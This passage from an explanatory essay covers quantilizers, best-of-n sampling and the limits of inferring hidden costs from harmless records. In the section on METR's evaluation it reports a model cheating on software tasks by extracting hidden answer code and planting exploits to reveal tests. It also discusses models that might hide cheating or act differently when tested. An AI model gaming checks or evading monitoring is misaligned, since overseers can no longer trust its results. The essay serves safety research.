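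*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) instead makes an agent cautious through its prior. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for a reward as low as −L. If L is 1,000, a new plan with a 1-in-1,000 chance of −L is worth about zero on average, even if it otherwise earns the maximum reward. An agent that usually earns 0.9 therefore has a strong reason to stick with what it knows. When its expected value falls to −1 or below, it hands control to a trusted mentor. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent matches or outperforms its best mentor almost all the time in the long run, and that its own optimisation never causes a sufficiently simple kind of event before a mentor has.

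More recently, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposed using a predictor trained to estimate probabilities without regard to the effects of its answers. A guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm too far above those of staying silent. For rare harms, a threshold of ln 10 allows about ten times the chance of harm from staying silent, much like a harm multiplier of 10. The paper argues that training is unlikely to produce a predictor that systematically hides danger, because hiding it would take many coordinated errors that training doesn't reward. The guarantee is relative to the probabilities that the data and prior support, and it doesn't cover harm from honest mistakes caused by too little data.

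### When the true cost function has no weight

Bayesian updating multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by how well it predicted the evidence, so a hypothesis that starts at zero stays there whatever the evidence. Suppose the bold action is worth −1,000 points, but the designers considered only values of 0.9 and 10. Its average value then looks attractive, and even repeated disasters can't raise the probability of −1,000 above zero. When observations are independent, probability moves towards the theories that predict the data best. Those theories may be badly wrong about a rare harm, because rare events have little effect on how well a theory fits ordinary data.

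The cautious bounds also fail if P* is zero, because no positive α is then less than δ · P*. Some terms in Ebtekar and Cohen's performance bound grow with ln(1/w), where w is the prior weight on the true environment. Reducing w from 1% to one in a million only triples these terms, but they become infinite when w is zero. A prior can therefore be quite inaccurate as long as it doesn't rule out the truth. Minimax regret and baseline comparisons don't use probabilities, but they also lose their guarantees if the true costs are outside the set.

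This can happen because of how the designers represent the world. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of describing terrain by its red, green and blue colour values. No weighted sum of those values is likely to capture which terrain is dangerous, so no amount of inference over the weights will find the true reward.

It may also be unavoidable for complete theories of the world. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, point out that a system is smaller than the world that contains it, so it can't store a fully accurate model of that world. The 2024 committee paper suggests looking for bounds that need only partial explanations of the evidence, but leaves this to future work. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) discusses the related problem that a prediction conditional on a zero-probability event is undefined. It proposes that a guardrail reject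 questions whose premise is too improbable, especially if harm could result.

A quantilizer's bound doesn't use a list of cost functions, so it also covers hazards the designers forgot, such as lava.

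## What can experience reveal about the unknown costs?

Experience can show that ordinary actions rarely do harm, but it gives little information about actions that people almost never take. A quantilizer's guarantee limits its expected harm to a multiple of the average harm under the reference distribution, and designers would most naturally estimate that average from a record of people acting without causing harm. Such a record can support a useful guarantee for mild optimisation but not for strong optimisation.

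### What 10,000 harmless actions certify

Suppose the designers watch 10,000 independent actions from the reference distribution and see no harm. If a fraction p of the reference's actions are harmful, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^10,000. This is about 5% when p is 0.0003, and smaller when p is higher. The designers can therefore be 95% confident that p is below about 0.0003. (In general, the limit is about 3 divided by the number of harmless actions.)

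A quantilizer can make harmful actions up to 1/q times as likely as they are under its base distribution. If the record limits the base rate of harm to 0.0003, then with q = 0.01 the limit on the quantilizer's rate of harm is 0.03. With q = 0.0001, the calculation gives 3, so the record provides no limit, because a probability can't exceed 1.

| q | Limit on the harm rate after 10,000 harmless actions | Harmless actions needed for a limit of 1% |
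|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.03% | 300 |
| 0.1 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 0.01 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 0.0001 | None | 3 million |
| 0.000001 | None | 300 million |

Looking only at the best actions in the record gives the same answer. About 100 of the 10,000 actions are in the top 1%, and finding all 100 harmless gives a limit of about 3%. Only about one is in the top 0.01%, and a single harmless action provides almost no evidence. Designers can save effort by checking only the top-ranked actions for harm, but they still have to draw about 30,000 actions to get 300 in the top 1%.

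A low rate of harm also doesn't imply a low average cost. If no action can cost more than 5,000 points, a rate of 0.0003 limits the reference's average cost to 1.5 points. Without a ceiling on the cost of an action, the rate doesn't limit the average. Suppose one in 100,000 of the reference's actions costs 50 million points. Its average cost is then at least 500 points, but there is about a 90% chance that a record of 10,000 actions includes no such action.

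All of this assumes the observers notice harm when it happens. A drug whose side effects appear after ten years would look harmless in a one-year trial, however many patients took part.

### Two cost functions that fit the same record

Suppose there are two equally likely hypotheses about a system's hidden costs. Under the first, every action is harmless. Under the second, the highest-scoring action costs a billion points and every other action is harmless. If the reference takes that action once in a million choices, there is a 99% chance that it won't appear in a record of 10,000 actions, and both hypotheses will then fit the record perfectly. Someone who learns only that those 10,000 actions did no harm should raise the probability of the harmless hypothesis from 50% to 50.25%. A quantilizer with q = 0.000001 would take the highest-scoring action every time, so its expected cost is zero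 under the first hypothesis and a billion points under the second.

The designers could rule out the second hypothesis with a structural assumption, such as that cost rises in proportion to the size of a trade. But they can't confirm from a record of small trades that the pattern continues for large ones. A market may absorb orders smoothly until it runs out of buyers, and a straight line would fit every trade made before that point. To justify the assumption, the designers need evidence about how the harm arises, such as how many buyers are waiting and at what prices.

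Demski and Garrabrant call this kind of failure extremal Goodhart. The stated goal tracks the true one over the ordinary range, but optimisation pushes the system outside that range. They warn that weak optimisation may not reveal the problem. They also discuss an adversarial version, in which something in the system's search space waits until testing is over to manipulate the stated goal.

They make a related criticism of quantilizers. Designers must find a trusted distribution and estimate its average error. They then have a setting that seems to improve performance as they adjust it, until the system fails, possibly without warning. Suppose the designers of the system above lower q in steps and run 1,000 trials at each step. The chance of completing a step without a disaster is 99% at q = 0.1, 90% at q = 0.01, 37% at q = 0.001 and about 1 in 23,000 at q = 0.0001. The score improves at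 every step, and two steps without a disaster would encourage them to continue. The first accident is a useful warning if the harm is minor, but it comes too late if the harm is catastrophic.

### Hidden costs that cancel out

Taylor raised a different worry about the reference, that ordinary actions might have large hidden effects, good and bad, through long chains of consequences. Leaving home a minute later could cause a fatal car accident or prevent one. People can't predict which, so the effects cancel out on average, and a record of how things usually turn out shows nothing unusual.

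Suppose each action has a hidden effect of either +1,000 or −1,000 points, and the reference takes the two kinds equally often. The effects average zero, but the reference's average cost, which counts only harm, is 500 points. With q = 0.1, the guarantee limits the expected cost to 5,000 points, which is useless because no action costs more than 1,000.

Whether quantilizing does damage here depends on how the actions are ranked. If the scores are unrelated to the hidden effects, the benefits still offset the harms among the top tenth of actions. But if the top tenth contains only harmful actions, the quantilizer discards the benefits that balanced them, and its hidden loss averages 1,000 points. Taylor suggested that a superintelligence might be able to tell harmful actions from beneficial ones, but she left open how serious the problem is in practice.

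### When harm gathers near the top

The practical case for quantilizing rests on the intuition, described in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), that finding a way to game a goal takes more optimisation than finding the behaviour the designers wanted. If so, some intermediate amount of optimisation would beat ordinary human performance without finding the exploits. The paper still says that limiting optimisation probably isn't worthwhile, because it weakens the system's planning everywhere, including where the goal has no flaw.

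Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, analysed when the intuition holds. In the favourable case, most actions have modest scores and little hidden cost. A smaller group scores higher and is still nearly harmless, and a tiny group scores highest and does great harm. Quantilizing works if most of the actions above the cut-off come from the middle group.

In the running example, suppose that actions 991 to 1,000 have a hidden cost of 2,000 points each and all the others are harmless:

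| q | Average score | Average hidden cost | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 500.5 | 20 | 480.5 |
| 0.5 | 750.5 | 40 | 710.5 |
| 0.2 | 900.5 | 100 | 800.5 |
| 0.1 | 950.5 | 200 | 750.5 |
| 0.01 | 995.5 | 2,000 | −1,004.5 |

Armstrong described two ways of getting the cut-off wrong, and both appear here. The system keeps too many mediocre actions if q is too large, and only harmful ones if q is too small. In a third case, high scores always come with high costs. If every action scoring above 500 costs 2,000 points, no value of q does better than imitation, and even imitation averages −499.5. Armstrong concluded that in such a case the designers have chosen a terrible goal.

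He also considered a rule that picks at random from all actions scoring within some percentage of the maximum. It is less likely than a quantilizer to admit mediocre actions, but more likely to keep only harmful ones. If one action is worth 1,000 points and the other 999 are worth 1 point each, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 takes the valuable action 1% of the time. A rule that picks from within 10% of the maximum takes it every time, with a density ratio of 1,000.

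Armstrong thought his rule would work best with a capped goal that the system can reach safely. His example is an AI whose utility stops rising once it has made one paperclip, in a room with simple machinery for melting and stretching steel. People can see how to make a paperclip with that equipment, so at least one safe plan gets close to the maximum score, and many similar plans probably do too. This argument relies on human judgement about what is safe, and Armstrong acknowledged that such judgement can be wrong.

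Designers can sometimes learn from experience which of these cases they face. In the table's example, a record of 10,000 actions would contain about 100 harmful ones, all from the top of the ranking, so the designers could see where in the ranking the harmful actions begin. If the harmful group had a reference probability of one in a million, a record of the same length would probably contain no harmful actions.

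### Carey's games

In 2019, Carey ran an early test of quantilizers on three simulated games. For each game, Carey ranked recordings of human play by the flawed stated goal and trained a network to imitate the top 50%, 25%, 10% or 1%. Mountain Car (901 recordings) and Hopper (3,835) had more data than Video Pinball.

The maximisers' failures fit Armstrong's favourable case, in which the worst behaviour has the highest scores. The Mountain Car agent stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish line, the Hopper agent leaned forward until it fell over, and the Pinball agent trapped the ball between the bumpers. But these failures are weak evidence about how often the worst behaviour scores highest, since Carey chose Video Pinball for its already known bumper trick.

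Quantilizing clearly beat imitation only in Hopper, and only with q = 0.01. In the human recordings, players who leaned further forward also tended to perform better. The maximiser leaned much further than any sensible player would, and at that extreme, leaning forward no longer went with good performance. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation, although the paper's abstract describes quantilization as outperforming the baselines.

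The Pinball results are hard to interpret. In the other two games, a smaller q led to a higher stated score, as the theory predicts. Pinball showed no clear trend, so the trained networks may not have been optimising the stated goal to any useful degree.

### Best-of-n as a near-quantilizer

Modern AI systems provide much more evidence because developers often use best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers. If the system draws fresh answers each time, no answer becomes more than n times as likely, so best-of-n satisfies the guarantee with a harm multiplier of n.

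Unlike a quantilizer, it has no sharp cut-off. If a fraction u of the reference's answers score below a given one, the density ratio of that answer is about

n · u^(n−1).

With n = 100, the ratio is close to 100 for the best answers, 37 at the 99th percentile and almost zero at the median. In the running example, best-of-100 averages 990.6 points, compared with 995.5 for the quantilizer with the same multiplier. The reference in these systems is usually the model itself, so the guarantee limits harm to a multiple of what the model ordinarily causes, which may be more or less than a person would cause.

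*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* gives a formula for the average true reward that best-of-n can lose compared with a better policy. Let R be the range of the reward, ε the root mean square error of the reward model on the base model's answers, and C the average density ratio of the better policy on its own answers. Once n is large enough compared with C, the loss is at most about

R · C · log(R/ε)/n + √n · ε,

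ignoring constant factors. The first term shrinks as n grows, because a good answer is more likely to appear among the candidates. The second term grows because the system has more chances to find an answer that the reward model overrates. If the reward ranges from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.05, the second term is 0.2 for n = 16 and 1 for n = 400, at which point the bound allows the whole reward to disappear.

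The paper also proves that losses of about √n · ε do occur for some combinations of model and reward. It proposes a chi-squared penalty, which lets the system draw more samples without optimising any harder. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) replies that best-of-n is already optimal if developers choose n well and measure performance by how often its answers win comparisons. It agrees that best-of-n remains vulnerable to reward hacking.

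### What happens to true performance as n grows

Actual losses are often much smaller than the formula allows. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* tested a small language model, Phi-3-Mini, on three sets of questions with four reward models and n = 8,192. Selection improved average accuracy in ten of the twelve combinations, by as much as 42% on the MATH set of advanced problems. Accuracy fell by 5.6% in the other two, which both used the smallest reward model. On grade-school maths with that reward model, accuracy rose with n and then fell, while the reward model's scores kept rising.

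*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes the same two phases. The reward model guides selection well at small n, but at large n selection reaches answers of a kind that was rare in the reward model's training data.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, explain when the second phase begins. They treat selection as a contest between the best-scoring right answer and the best-scoring wrong one. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers have more widely spread scores, extra samples help at first, and eventually wrong answers win almost every time. When both sets of scores follow bell curves, the highest wrong score catches up with the highest right score at roughly

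n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)],

where μ_c and μ_w are the average scores of right and wrong answers, and σ_c and σ_w are their standard deviations.

Suppose the averages differ by 1 point and right answers have a standard deviation of 1. If wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.4, the turning point is at about 23 samples. If their standard deviation is 1.2, the turning point is at about 268,000. A developer who tested the second system with up to 1,000 samples would see no sign of the coming decline, and a small error in estimating the spread would make the estimated turning point wrong by a factor of thousands.

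Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs, mostly from maths and programming. Right answers had higher average scores, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more, so the conditions for an eventual decline seem to be common. They also propose an early-stopping rule that fits two bell curves to the scores as they arrive and estimates n* without knowing which answers are right. Where reward hacking occurred, the rule improved accuracy and used fewer samples. It relies on the structural assumption that answers the system hasn't yet drawn will follow the same curves, and a rare exploit with an enormous score wouldn't fit them.

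Wrong answers to maths problems are a mild harm. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured safety violations directly, using simulated robots that had to move objects without touching obstacles or human hands. At each decision, a model proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements, and a physics simulator with deliberate errors picked the one it rated best for safety and progress. In one version, the simulator's predictions of object positions had random errors of about 10 centimetres.

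Across 60 tasks and three kinds of error, robots using a flawed simulator were slightly safer on average when they chose from 75 candidates instead of one. The share of episodes with a violation fell from 10.3% to 9.1%, compared with 4.5% when the simulator was perfect. The worst-case guarantee is useless here because 75 times 10.3% is far above 100%, and the multipliers compound when a robot makes up to 40 such choices per episode.

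Safety got worse on some tasks, which the average does not show. When the robot had to place a banana and the simulator underestimated how strongly its arm would respond, the violation rate rose from 40% to 80% as the number of candidates increased from 5 to 50. Khattar and colleagues chose this example because the effect was strong, and each setting had ten episodes, so the number of violations rose from four to eight.

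Their count of undetected violations is more informative. They rejected every action the simulator predicted to be unsafe, then checked the chosen actions in an accurate simulator. With random errors in object positions, the number of decisions that led to an unsafe action rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. No filter based on the first simulator's predictions could have caught these actions. Harmful actions did therefore gather among the top-ranked ones, but their number rose by a factor of 1.7 while the largest possible density ratio rose by a factor of 15.

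Hedging helped somewhat. When the system chose at random among high-scoring candidates, giving better ones more weight, violations fell from 9.5% to 7.2% in the version where the simulated arm responded too strongly. The best amount of randomness depended on the kind of error, so developers would need to know something about their checker's mistakes to set it well.

### When a capable model cheats on the test

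Capable models can also find flaws in a stated goal without anyone sampling thousands of answers. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled human would need. The stated goal was to pass each task's checks, while the intended goal was to solve the task within its rules. Sometimes the model passed the checks without achieving the intended goal. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer, and in others it hid exploits in intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would face.

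| How METR treats detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The first and last estimates differ by a factor of more than 20. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement of the model's capabilities, but they show that stated and intended success can differ greatly in a recent model. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate, so at least some of the cheating was concentrated where honest success was hardest. The result can't be used to estimate a harm multiplier, because the model isn't a quantilizer and its rate of cheating depends on the prompts and the wording of the tasks.

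The evaluation also raises a problem for learning about costs from a clean record. METR found the visible cheating somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that OpenAI's monitoring would catch worse behaviour too. METR might become more concerned if future models showed much less visible cheating, since those models could have learned to avoid detection. The calculation with 10,000 harmless actions assumes that harm is equally visible whenever it occurs. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, more tests of the same kind won't correct the estimate.

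### Typical costs and rare ones

Best-of-n measurements give designers good reason to doubt that typical costs are close to the worst case. A multiplier of 8,192 often came with better answers, and a multiplier of 75 came with slightly fewer accidents. A developer asking whether modest selection will improve a chatbot's maths should rely on tests like these, and would lose a lot by planning for the worst cost function instead.

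But the tests measured frequent, limited harms. A wrong answer means one failed maths problem, however strange the answer is, and a simulated robot can't injure anyone. If one action in ten million were catastrophic, the average would barely change, because the catastrophe would almost certainly not appear in the sample, and it would count as a single failure if it did.

Yano and colleagues scored about 28.8 million answers. If experts had checked every one for some severe harm and found none, the 95% upper limit on that harm's rate would be about one in ten million for that mix of models and problems. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would then have a limit of about one in 100,000, which might be good enough for many uses. For a system that searches for the best action in ten million, the same record would give no limit. Its designers would need to know something about the rare actions, such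 as how much damage they could physically do.
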